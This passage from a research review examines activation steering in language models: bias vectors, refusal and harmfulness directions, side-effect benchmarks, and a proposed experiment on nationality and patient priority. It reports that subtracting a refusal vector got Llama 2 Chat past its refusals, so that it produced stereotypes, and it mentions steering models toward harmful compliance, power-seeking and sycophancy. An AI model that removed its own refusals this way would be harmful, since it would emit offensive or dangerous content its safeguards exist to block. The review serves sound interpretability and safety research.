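In the 3B model, the probes steered as well as the uncorrected contrast directions. In the 8B model, where Pan and colleagues measured the cosines, neither had much effect. Other studies also contradict a strict division between directions that detect and directions that steer. Han and colleagues found that probes with an F1 of about 0.95 had 61–71% of the steering effect of a difference in means, and Jin and colleagues steered successfully with probes.

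The correction deals with *spillover*, the effect of steering one value on others. Contrast directions for different values overlap heavily, with cosines from 0.54 to 0.87 in the 3B model. Suppose two of them have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. Adding one unit of the first also raises the reading on the second by 0.8. To raise only the first, one can add 2.78 units of it and subtract 2.22 units of the second. The readings then change by 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1 and 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0. For any number of directions, the doses are

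α = G⁻¹ w

where w lists the desired changes and G contains the cosines between the directions.

This guarantees the readings but not the text the model writes. In the 3B model, the correction raised the win rate on the intended value only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Most of the improvement came from the other values, whose win rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. A win rate of 50% means no change, so uncorrected steering had not increased the emphasis on other values in this test, despite the large overlap. The correction mostly made the model emphasise them less than it normally would.

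### Comparing a group direction with a value direction

A cosine near zero between two directions does not by itself show that they stand for separate concepts. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the average cosine between a probe and a contrast direction for the same value was only about 0.04. A cosine of 0.04 between a probe for Swiss nationality and a contrast direction for benevolence would therefore not be enough to conclude that the model represents the two separately. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found that preference probes for different personas were nearly at right angles but still predicted the other personas' choices.

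A high cosine can also be misleading. In the 3B model, the contrast directions for two different values, social justice and future generations, had a cosine of 0.87. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to a general tendency to be opinionated, which every persona prompt encourages. A group direction built from prompts like "You are a Swiss patient" might overlap with a prompted value direction only because both represent playing a role.

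A fairer comparison would use the same method, tokens and layer for both directions, and subtract the component that all directions of that kind share. The researcher could also build each direction a second time with another method, to see how low the cosine can be between two directions for the same concept. If the nationality and benevolence directions are no further apart than two versions of the benevolence direction, the angle between them is not evidence that they are separate.

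## Steering against stereotypes and its side effects

The angle between two directions can mislead, so researchers can instead steer a model along one direction and record what else changes. They have often done this with directions meant to capture bias, usually to try to remove it. If steering against stereotypes also changes a model's moral judgments, the direction may contain more than an association, or the model may use some of the same mechanisms for stereotypes and moral judgments.

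### Stereotype pairs in Llama 2 Chat

In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) tried to make a small chat model from 2023 more biased, to test how well its alignment training held up. They used StereoSet, a dataset that pairs stereotyped statements with anti-stereotyped ones, and added their own gender examples. They turned each pair into a question with answers A and B. For gender, race and religion separately, they used the difference in means between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers as a bias vector.

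Lu and Rimsky then had the model complete sentences such as "The woman worked as a" and "The Black man worked as a". Without steering, it gave stereotyped answers about gender but refused to complete the sentences about race and religion. They didn't test why. Alignment training may have covered race and religion more thoroughly. The wording could also matter, because "the woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "the White man" draws attention to race in a sentence about work.

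Adding the bias vectors, which was meant to produce more stereotypes, made the model refuse every prompt, including the gender prompts it had answered before. Much stronger steering didn't change this. Lu and Rimsky got past the refusals by also subtracting a refusal vector. With the race vector, the model then described the woman as a teacher, the man as a software engineer and the Muslim man as a terrorist, so a vector built from racial stereotypes also produced stereotypes about gender and religion. With the gender vector, it described both the woman and the man as doctors. These are individual completions, so they don't show how often each vector has such effects.

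All three bias vectors had a negative cosine with the refusal vector, with gender closest to zero. Adding a bias vector made refusal more likely, the opposite of what the angles alone would suggest. This is probably because later layers detect offensive content and trigger a refusal, much as a group direction could feed into a separate priority direction.

The cosine similarity between the gender and race vectors was about 0.8 in the chat model and lower in the base model. The other pairs of bias vectors were also more similar in the chat model. Lu and Rimsky suggest that alignment training leads the model to group different biases together as topics to refuse. If so, much of what the vectors share may represent offensive text in general. The A/B format could also make the vectors similar, although they were less similar in the base model.

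### Why stereotype pairs give a mixed vector

Suppose a researcher subtracts the activation for "The Swiss patient is poor" from the one for "The Swiss patient is rich". Nationality largely cancels out because it is the same in both sentences, so a "stereotype" vector built from such pairs would mostly be a wealth direction. To cancel wealth as well, the researcher needs an equal number of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is "The Bolivian patient is poor".

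In this example with invented numbers, the first coordinate is wealth (+1 for rich, −1 for poor), the second is agreement with the stereotype (+1 if the sentence agrees, −1 if it contradicts it), and the third is offensiveness (1 for "The Bolivian patient is poor", 0 for the other sentences). The table shows the average difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

| Pairs used | Wealth | Stereotype | Offensiveness |
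|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bolivian only | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal numbers | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three Swiss to one Bolivian | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

Subtracting the last vector to reduce stereotyping would also make the model represent every patient as poorer. Balancing the pairs fixes this, but the vector still contains offensiveness and whatever response the model learned to give to offensive text. The trait can also reintroduce nationality. The activation for "prostate" carried a male signal in the medical experiments, and "poor" might similarly strengthen the representation of "Bolivian".

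The texts used to build a vector also limit where it works. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight bias vectors from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. The vectors improved scores by 12.8% on BBQ and 8.3% on another test, CLEAR-Bias, but only 1% on StereoSet. A vector for bias in general would probably have transferred better, though StereoSet may be harder to improve on.

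### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering with sparse autoencoder features doesn't require contrast pairs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 such features related to bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering factors between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in tests of general knowledge, but factors outside that range reduced it sharply.

Even within the safe range, the features had effects you wouldn't expect from their names. Raising a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9%. As with probes, a feature's effect on the output needn't match what it detects. The model may also have learned that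 people who oppose abortion often oppose immigration, in which case an association about a political group would be changing the positions the model takes.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine of BBQ's categories, but they may not have weakened any stereotype. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model can improve its score just by picking someone less often. A third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split that random answers would also give.

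### Measuring side effects across many behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, built a benchmark to measure side effects systematically, and later expanded it under the name *SteeringSafety*. The expanded version covers Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with some extra tests on smaller Qwen models. The researchers steered each model to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination (making things up), or to comply with harmful requests. They then tested it on the behaviours they hadn't steered:

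- *Social behaviours* include flattering the user's opinions, claiming human traits, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging the user to form a friendship with the model.
- *Normative judgment* includes simple moral dilemmas and a choice between left-wing and right-wing statements.
- *Epistemic integrity* includes common misconceptions and whether the model changes the meaning of a text it rewrites.
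- *Reasoning* includes school-level and expert-level science questions.

The comparison covered five steering methods. Two compute a difference in means and remove it, one by ablation and the other by affine concept editing. A third adds a difference in means computed from multiple-choice questions. The other two add the main axis of variation, one computing it from the activations themselves and the other from differences between random pairs of activations.

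If y is a normal score between 0 and 1 and y′ is the score after steering, the two main measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² )

Effectiveness measures how much the behaviours the researchers meant to change improved, as a share of the possible improvement. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, so effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in the other behaviours. For example, side effects of +3, −4 and 0 percentage points give an entanglement of 2.9. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight.

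The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined across the five methods and three main models. It leaves out the political questions.

| Side effect on | Steering against bias | Steering against hallucination | Steering against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 3.7 | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| Normative judgment | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Hallucination | 2.2 | – | 3.2 |
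| Bias | – | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |

Steering against bias had much smaller side effects than steering against refusal, which in one case lowered the score on moral dilemmas by 26%. But steering against bias still affected social behaviours and normative judgment over four times as much as it affected reasoning. Testing only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), however, found that steering a refusal feature lowered both factual and reasoning scores.

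Most of the side effects were harmful. Of the 858 scores that changed, 60% got worse. These accounted for 84% of the squared change, so the losses were larger than the gains. With bias steering, 93% of the squared change in normative judgment was harmful.

The figures for social behaviours are less certain. Each of those tests has only about 110 prompts, so 3.7 points corresponds to about four answers, and the language model that graded them agreed only moderately well with people. It would help to know how much steering along a random direction of the same strength changes these scores. The normative figure is based on 750 moral dilemmas, but in these the model has to find the right answer, not choose between two people. None of the tests measures whether steering against bias changes whom a model favours.

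The results also depended heavily on the model. Ablating a difference in means reduced bias in Qwen 2.5 7B with few side effects, but increased it in the 1.5B model.

The steering strengths give another reason to doubt that the vectors represent bias alone. For the multiple-choice method, Siu and colleagues tried strengths from −3 to 3 and kept the one that worked best on separate validation questions. In three of the five models, the best strength for reducing explicit bias was negative, which means it pushed activations away from the unbiased examples and towards the biased ones. A vector that represented only "less biased" should work best at a positive strength, although the differences between strengths may have been small.

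### Implicit bias, explicit bias and politics

The benchmark measures implicit bias with BBQ, whose questions resemble the one about the grandfather and the phone. It measures explicit bias by asking models whether they agree with toxic statements about social groups. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering that reduced implicit bias sometimes made explicit bias worse. The opposite happened in Llama 3 70B, where explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose after alignment training.

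This happened with *conditional steering*, which changes the activations only if they resemble those from the kind of prompt researchers want to affect. If the steering had applied only to BBQ questions, the answers about toxic statements would have stayed the same. But Siu and colleagues chose the condition by comparing BBQ with ordinary instructions. The questions about toxic statements also mention social groups and are multiple-choice, so they could easily have met the condition. The vector might then have carried over a tendency that helps on BBQ, such as avoiding a definite answer, to a test where the right answer is to disagree.

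Steering a model towards morality can also increase its bias, contrary to expectation. Siu and colleagues built vectors from the moral dilemmas and used them to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards the correct answers. Two of the five methods improved the model's moral judgments but increased both its implicit and explicit bias.

Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right, with some shifts of 25% or more. The cause is more likely specific to each model or to the vectors built from it. If language models in general linked accuracy to one side of politics, both should have moved the same way.

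These shifts also show only which of two answers a model gave a higher probability, and a user would often have received neither. When Siu and colleagues scored the text that the models wrote, 35% of Gemma's answers and 67% of Llama's were not valid choices, so they compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead.

### Orthogonalised steering

If side effects come from overlapping vectors, correcting for the overlap should reduce them. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried this, mainly in Llama 2 7B Chat. Instead of adding a fixed amount of a vector, their method moves the activation to a chosen position along it, as affine concept editing does. With two overlapping vectors, setting the second position disturbs the first, so they write the relevant part of the activation as

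z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the two directions, each with length 1. They then set z₁ and z₂ together, which makes the order irrelevant.

To measure interference, they steered one trait while varying the strength of another, and calculated how much the first trait's score varied. For pairs with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, orthogonalisation reduced this variation from 1.508 with ordinary steering to 0.827. Setting the positions one after the other gave 0.975 for the trait set first and 0.355 for the trait set second. Orthogonalisation therefore spreads the remaining interference evenly between the traits but doesn't minimise it.

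Despite the method's name, u₁ and u₂ still overlap, so raising z₁ also raises the activation's projection onto u₂. Later layers may respond to that change. The correction that Pan and colleagues used for value vectors prevents it, but has to move the activation in a direction other than u₁.

Warmth and sycophancy were harder to separate. Without steering, the model gave warm answers 61.5% of the time and sycophantic ones 85% of the time. Steering only against sycophancy reduced sycophantic answers to 46%, but also reduced warm ones to 26.5%. When Ogasawara and colleagues also steered towards warmth, ordinary steering raised warm answers to only 30%, while the orthogonalised methods raised them to 42–43%. They suspect that some of their examples express both traits, and they had almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic.

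Orthogonalising the steering vectors didn't help with social bias. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.5% on BBQ without steering, 72% with the method that sets positions, and 69.5% with that method and orthogonalised vectors.

### Mixed vectors or shared machinery

A steering vector can have a side effect for two reasons. The contrast data may have varied two things at once, as in the wealth example, so that the vector mixes them. Or the vector may capture only the intended difference, but the model may use some of the same mechanisms for both behaviours. Better data would remove the first kind of side effect but not the second.

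There is some evidence for each explanation. The shortage of warm but not sycophantic examples suggests that mixed data is a cause of the interference. However, Ogasawara and colleagues found interference even between traits whose directions hardly overlapped. The directions for wealth-seeking and short-term thinking had a cosine of only 0.028, but the wealth score still varied by 0.571 under ordinary steering and by 0.223 with the orthogonalised method. Overlap between the two vectors can't explain much of this variation, although strong steering may disturb the model in general.

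In Anthropic's preliminary tests, prompts also had off-target effects on political answers comparable to those of feature steering. Prompts contain no steering vector, so a badly built vector can't explain their effects. Siu and colleagues likewise suspect that shared mechanisms for interpreting prompts are involved, but they haven't tested this.

Researchers could distinguish the two causes by building a stereotype vector from equal numbers of four kinds of text: offensive stereotypes, polite stereotypes, offensive remarks that contradict a stereotype, and polite remarks that contradict one. Offensiveness would then cancel out. If steering along the new vector still produced stereotypes but no longer triggered refusals, the refusals in Llama 2 Chat came from offensiveness mixed into the original vector.

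If the refusals remained, researchers could steer along the clean vector again while holding later-layer activations along the refusal direction at their unsteered values. If this stopped the refusals but not the stereotypes, steering along the clean vector was causing refusals by changing later activations along the refusal direction. If it stopped both, the two behaviours probably share a mechanism, provided that holding a random direction fixed doesn't have the same effect.

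In the hospital case, the researcher would measure which patient the model chooses instead of whether it refuses. They would build a stereotype vector from texts balanced for wealth, nationality and offensiveness, then steer along it while the model chooses between a Swiss and a Bolivian patient. If the choice changed, they would repeat the test with the priority direction held fixed to see whether the stereotype affects the choice through that direction.

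## Experiments that separated closely linked directions

No published study seems to have compared how steering a model along an association direction and along a priority direction affects the same choices. But researchers have tried to separate other representations that usually occur together, such as the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal of it, and the designs of those experiments would suit the hospital case.

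These experiments test for a double dissociation, a concept from the study of brain damage. If one injury impairs reading more than speech, reading may just be more fragile, but a second injury that impairs speech more than reading rules out that explanation. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports this pattern in a language model whose activations were changed by equal amounts in either direction or length. Changes in length reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for changes in direction. But changes in direction impaired general text prediction far more, so neither kind of change was more disruptive on both measures.

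### Harmfulness and refusal

Language models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but there are exceptions, such as when a model refuses a harmless request to explain how to "strangle" financial options. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these exceptions to find out whether activations represent the harmfulness of the request or the model's refusal.

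The researchers recorded activations from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. For each token, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the exceptions resembled. These were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly resembled requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they mostly resembled requests that the model treated the same way. This suggests that the activations track mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly refusal at the end of the prompt.

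The difference in means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but this is weak evidence that they represent different things, because directions taken from different tokens may differ even when they represent the same thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that refusal directions with clearly different angles had similar effects on behaviour.

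Steering along either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Refusal counts alone therefore could not distinguish the two directions. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it had to use a word of agreement to report harm.

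For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

The harmfulness direction affected both the judgment of harm and the refusals, so this isn't a full double dissociation. The influence seems to run one way, from harmfulness to refusal, much as nationality might influence a separate priority.

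The comparison is also flawed because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, since adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. Some of the contrast may therefore come from which tokens they steered. The refusal direction may also mostly represent the word "No", since subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". Swapping the two answer words would test this, much as reassigning the letters did for Gao and colleagues. A direction for harm should then push the model towards "No", which would now mean "harmful", while a direction for the word "No" would have the same effect as before.

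The harmfulness directions were more specific to the kind of harm than the refusal directions were. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. If the hospital case is similar, the model might represent facts about patients along many directions but priority along only one.

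*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared a refusal direction with a moral-judgment direction, both taken from the last token of the prompt. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in a Llama model and 0.32 in a Qwen model. Activations at this token vary mainly in about 8 to 15 dimensions, so even unrelated directions can overlap a lot. In OLMo-3, about 5% of comparable random pairs had a cosine above 0.41. In 15 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√15, or about 0.26. A cosine of 0.10 is therefore unremarkable for unrelated directions, although Reblitz-Richardson interprets the two lowest cosines as active separation.

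More convincing evidence comes from a test that copied parts of OLMo-3's moral representation from one request to another. Copying a larger part changed the model's moral judgments more, but refusal changed no more than it did with a single direction for harm. The test used only 42 pairs of requests. In Llama, refusal responded to broader moral content, so models may link similar descriptions to decisions in different ways. *HARC* (2026) reports that harmfulness is separate from refusal in five model families, so this separation seems fairly general.

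### Rules, consequences and verdicts

Zhao and colleagues had to rely on whatever exceptions their models produced. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, instead built a dataset in which the framing of a question is uncorrelated with its correct verdict. Each example describes an action and asks whether it is acceptable, either given a rule or considering the outcomes for the people involved. The 720 training examples include 180 of each combination of framing (rule or outcomes) and verdict (acceptable or unacceptable).

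In each of three models, Shi trained one linear probe to detect the framing and another to detect the verdict. The table shows how readings along the two probes' directions correlate with the labels and with each other.

| Model | Framing direction with framing | Framing direction with verdict | Verdict direction with verdict | The two readings with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
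| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi calls this a double dissociation between orthogonal directions. Shi trained the probes separately and doesn't describe forcing the directions to be at right angles, which would have made the low correlations in the last column much less informative. Even so, the balanced data almost guarantees a low correlation there, because readings that closely follow uncorrelated labels can't be strongly correlated with each other. In Qwen, where the verdict direction had a correlation of 0.022 with framing, the other figures allow only a value between about −0.18 and 0.27. The low off-target correlations are also unsurprising, since *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) treats chance-level accuracy on other concepts as the expected result for such probes.

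Uncorrelated readings also don't show that the directions are at right angles, and Shi doesn't report the cosine between them. Even a low cosine would prove little, because training a probe can apparently remove much of what several concepts share. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes for six aspects of how models monitor their own processing. The average cosine between the probes was below 0.06 in all five models, but a single component explained 68–97% of the variation among the differences in means.

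There is also some doubt about what the framing direction represents. The correlations come from the training examples, and a probe with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labels on 720 examples. The framing probe classified all 240 new examples correctly, but so did baselines that only counted words and phrases. On 32 questions that Shi wrote with new wording, the probe classified 19 correctly, the better of these baselines 16, and a simple list of keywords 24. The direction may therefore mostly detect phrases like "given the social rule".

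The labels for the verdict direction come from the benchmarks, not from the models' answers. On the test examples, Qwen gave the correct verdict 61.3% of the time, while the verdict probe was right every time. So the direction tracks the correct verdict, or something correlated with it, rather than the model's own verdict. To find a priority direction, a researcher would have to fit the probe to the model's own choices.

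The steering results don't show a double dissociation, because Shi measured only one outcome, how strongly the model preferred "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and both directions changed it. In Qwen, on examples where the action was acceptable, the framing direction had a larger effect than the verdict direction. Steering along the framing direction raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.24, while subtracting the verdict direction lowered them by 1.11. Random directions also had a substantial effect, a little under half as large as that of the framing direction at a slightly lower dose.

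The paper's reported results are also inconsistent in the sign of the effect. For acceptable actions with a rule-based question, the change is +2.03 in one set of results and −1.08 in another, with the same model, layer and dose. Ablating the directions had almost no selective effect.

Some of the new questions formed ten pairs in which the two framings require opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine, and a 70-year-old patient was on the waiting list before a 10-year-old. Giving the dose to the older patient is acceptable under a first-come-first-served rule, but not if the question instead includes the fact that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life.

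Steering along the framing direction raised the number of correct answers to the rule-based questions from 4 to 7 out of 10 and left the number for the consequence-based questions at 8. Shi argues that this rules out a general push towards "acceptable". But in the doctor example, "acceptable" is the correct answer to the rule-based question, so a general push would also help there, and it might not change a confident "unacceptable" answer to the consequence-based one. Three changed answers are too few to distinguish these explanations. A better test would also measure whether the model justifies its answer with a rule or with consequences. Steering along the framing direction should change the justification more than the verdict, and steering along the verdict direction should do the reverse.

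### Readable, faithful and used

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether a probe can read information about a social group from a model's activations, whether groups that hold similar opinions in reality are also close together inside the model, and whether the model uses the information about groups in its answers. The main model was Mistral 7B before any alignment training. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, and the groups' real opinions came from the Pew American Trends Panel, a US survey.

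Robbani tested readability with probes on an attention head, a small component of a layer that moves information between tokens. The probes used the head's 128 activations to predict how a group left out of training would answer survey questions. Their predictions were 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own predictions.

The probes had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, so this result is not strong evidence that the head represents the groups. A baseline that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question did better. For groups defined by age and party, its average distance from the truth was 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe and 0.300 for the model's own answers. When Robbani ranked the groups by their predicted answers to a single question, the head's ranking had a correlation of between −0.05 and 0.07 with the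 real one, although sampling noise in the survey would have allowed more than 0.8.

To test faithfulness, Robbani measured how differently each pair of groups answered the survey and how far apart the model's activations were when the prompt contained only a description of each group. The rank correlation between the two distances was as high as 0.63 after correcting for the choice of the best of 1,024 heads, but only 0.21–0.32 for groups defined by race and religion. Similar wording in the descriptions explains some of the match, but after controlling for it, the correlation for one fixed head was still 0.35–0.59 for five of the six pairs of attributes.

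For the last property, Robbani first replaced the whole group description in the prompt. This moved the model's predictions only about 0.004 closer, on average, to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. Robbani then used activation patching to copy all 32 heads of layer 11 from one group's prompt into another's. The table compares the result with faithfulness, measured with and without a survey question in the prompt. A low p-value means the effect of patching is unlikely to be due to chance.

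| Attributes | Match with survey, group only | Match with survey, question included | p-value for patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Only the effect for race and ideology remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, although its match with the survey was among the weakest when the prompt contained only the group. Patching the most consistently faithful head alone never significantly shifted predictions in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved predictions slightly away from the target group's real answers on average, and it did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs of groups tested.

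Robbani concludes that a model can represent social groups accurately without using that representation. However, for most attributes the representation matched the survey much less closely once the prompt included a question, so the model may have had much less of it to use when it answered. Robbani replies that the match measured with a question in the prompt doesn't predict the effect of patching either, but six pairs of attributes are too few to show this convincingly. Patching one layer could also miss information that the model stores across several layers, and Robbani patched only Mistral 7B.

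The model was predicting other people's opinions and had nothing to allocate, so its answers aren't evidence of a priority. But the same three properties could occur separately in the hospital case.

### An illustration: crossing nationality with medical need

The following experiment combines the most useful parts of these designs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

The researcher writes notes about Swiss and Bolivian patients who are either severely or mildly ill, with equal numbers of each combination. The prompt then says either that an intensive care bed goes to the sicker patient or that a short-stay bed goes to the one with the milder illness. Changing the rule reverses who should get the bed without changing anything about the patients. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) uses a similar approach to study "us versus them" bias, with prompts that change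 either a group's identity or the words "we" and "they" while keeping the other the same.

The researcher shouldn't assume that the model will follow the rule. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, varying the groups and the number of people in each. In one example, prompts that pushed a DeepSeek model to save six old people over five young ones made it save the young more often. The researcher therefore has to fit utilities to the choices the model actually makes under each rule. Suppose they come out as follows:

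| Patient | Intensive care | Short-stay ward |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss, severely ill | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bolivian, severely ill | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Swiss, mildly ill | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bolivian, mildly ill | −1.5 | 0.5 |

This model follows both rules but also assigns Swiss patients 1 point more utility than equally ill Bolivian ones. A probe that detects only the severity of illness would have a correlation with utility of 0.89 in intensive care and −0.89 in the short-stay ward. A real priority direction should predict utility under both rules.

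Across the whole table, nationality and utility are correlated at 0.45. Shi's balanced labels ruled out such a correlation, but here the labels come from the model's own choices. A perfect priority probe would therefore show how much the model favours Swiss patients. A correlation near zero would mean the model has no overall preference between the nationalities.

The researcher builds both directions the same way, by giving the model the rule and one patient's note at a time and taking differences in means at the same token and layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) favors this method over logistic probes because the resulting directions tend to have more influence on a model's output. The group direction comes from comparing Swiss with Bolivian patients, and the priority direction from comparing patients with positive and negative utilities. In this example, the positive and negative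 sets each contain equal numbers of Swiss and Bolivian patients, so an imbalance in nationality can't affect the priority direction.

Two controls matter at this stage:

- **Varied cues:** Some notes should state a nationality, and others should mention only a birthplace or a first language. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the way a prompt signalled a person's group affected the responses more than which group it was.
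- **A baseline without activations:** Anyone who knows the rule, the illness and the nationality can predict most of this model's choices. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow, with accuracies of 0.81 to 0.97, but a classifier that saw only labels for the type of conflict reached 0.80. The notes should therefore also vary in age and chance of recovery, to test whether the probe can rank patients of the same nationality with equally severe illnesses.

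The researcher then shows the model two patients and steers along each direction at the words that describe one of them. She or he adds each direction to the same tokens, at a strength that matches its normal range, to avoid the problem in the refusal experiment. The model answers three questions in separate runs: who gets the bed, who has to wait, and which patient is Swiss. Asking who has to wait checks whether the priority direction only makes a patient more prominent, a possibility that Gilg and colleagues couldn't rule out for the preference vector.

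The three hypotheses about how the directions relate predict different results:

| Measurement | Separate directions | One direction | Group direction feeds a priority direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reading when the rule changes | Stays the same | Changes with priority | Stays the same |
| Priority reading for equally ill Swiss and Bolivian patients | Same | Different | Different |
| Steering along the group direction | Changes nationality answers only | Changes nationality answers and choices | Changes nationality answers and choices |
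| Steering along the priority direction | Changes choices only | Changes nationality answers and choices | Changes choices only |

Only separate directions would produce a double dissociation. If the group direction influences the priority direction, changing the group direction should affect the priority direction but not the reverse, as was the case for harmfulness and refusal.

Steering along the group direction might also have no effect because the method is too weak. To check this, the researcher can add a third rule under which a charity has paid for the bed and reserved it for Bolivian patients. If the model follows the rule, nationality must now influence its choice, so steering a Swiss patient's representation towards "Bolivian" should make that patient more likely to get the bed. If it doesn't, a lack of effect under the other rules means little. Replacing "Swiss" with "Bolivian"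 in the notes gives a comparison for the size of the effect. If the replacement changes 5% of the choices and steering changes 40%, steering is probably changing more than the nationality.

The experiment so far covers nationality but not stereotypes about it. To test a stereotype, the researcher would replace the group direction with an association direction, built from notes that swap which patient owns a house and which one cleans it. The researcher would also ask which patient is more likely to own a house, instead of which one is Swiss. A double dissociation would be strong evidence that the model represents that stereotype separately from its priorities, at least for these patients and rules.
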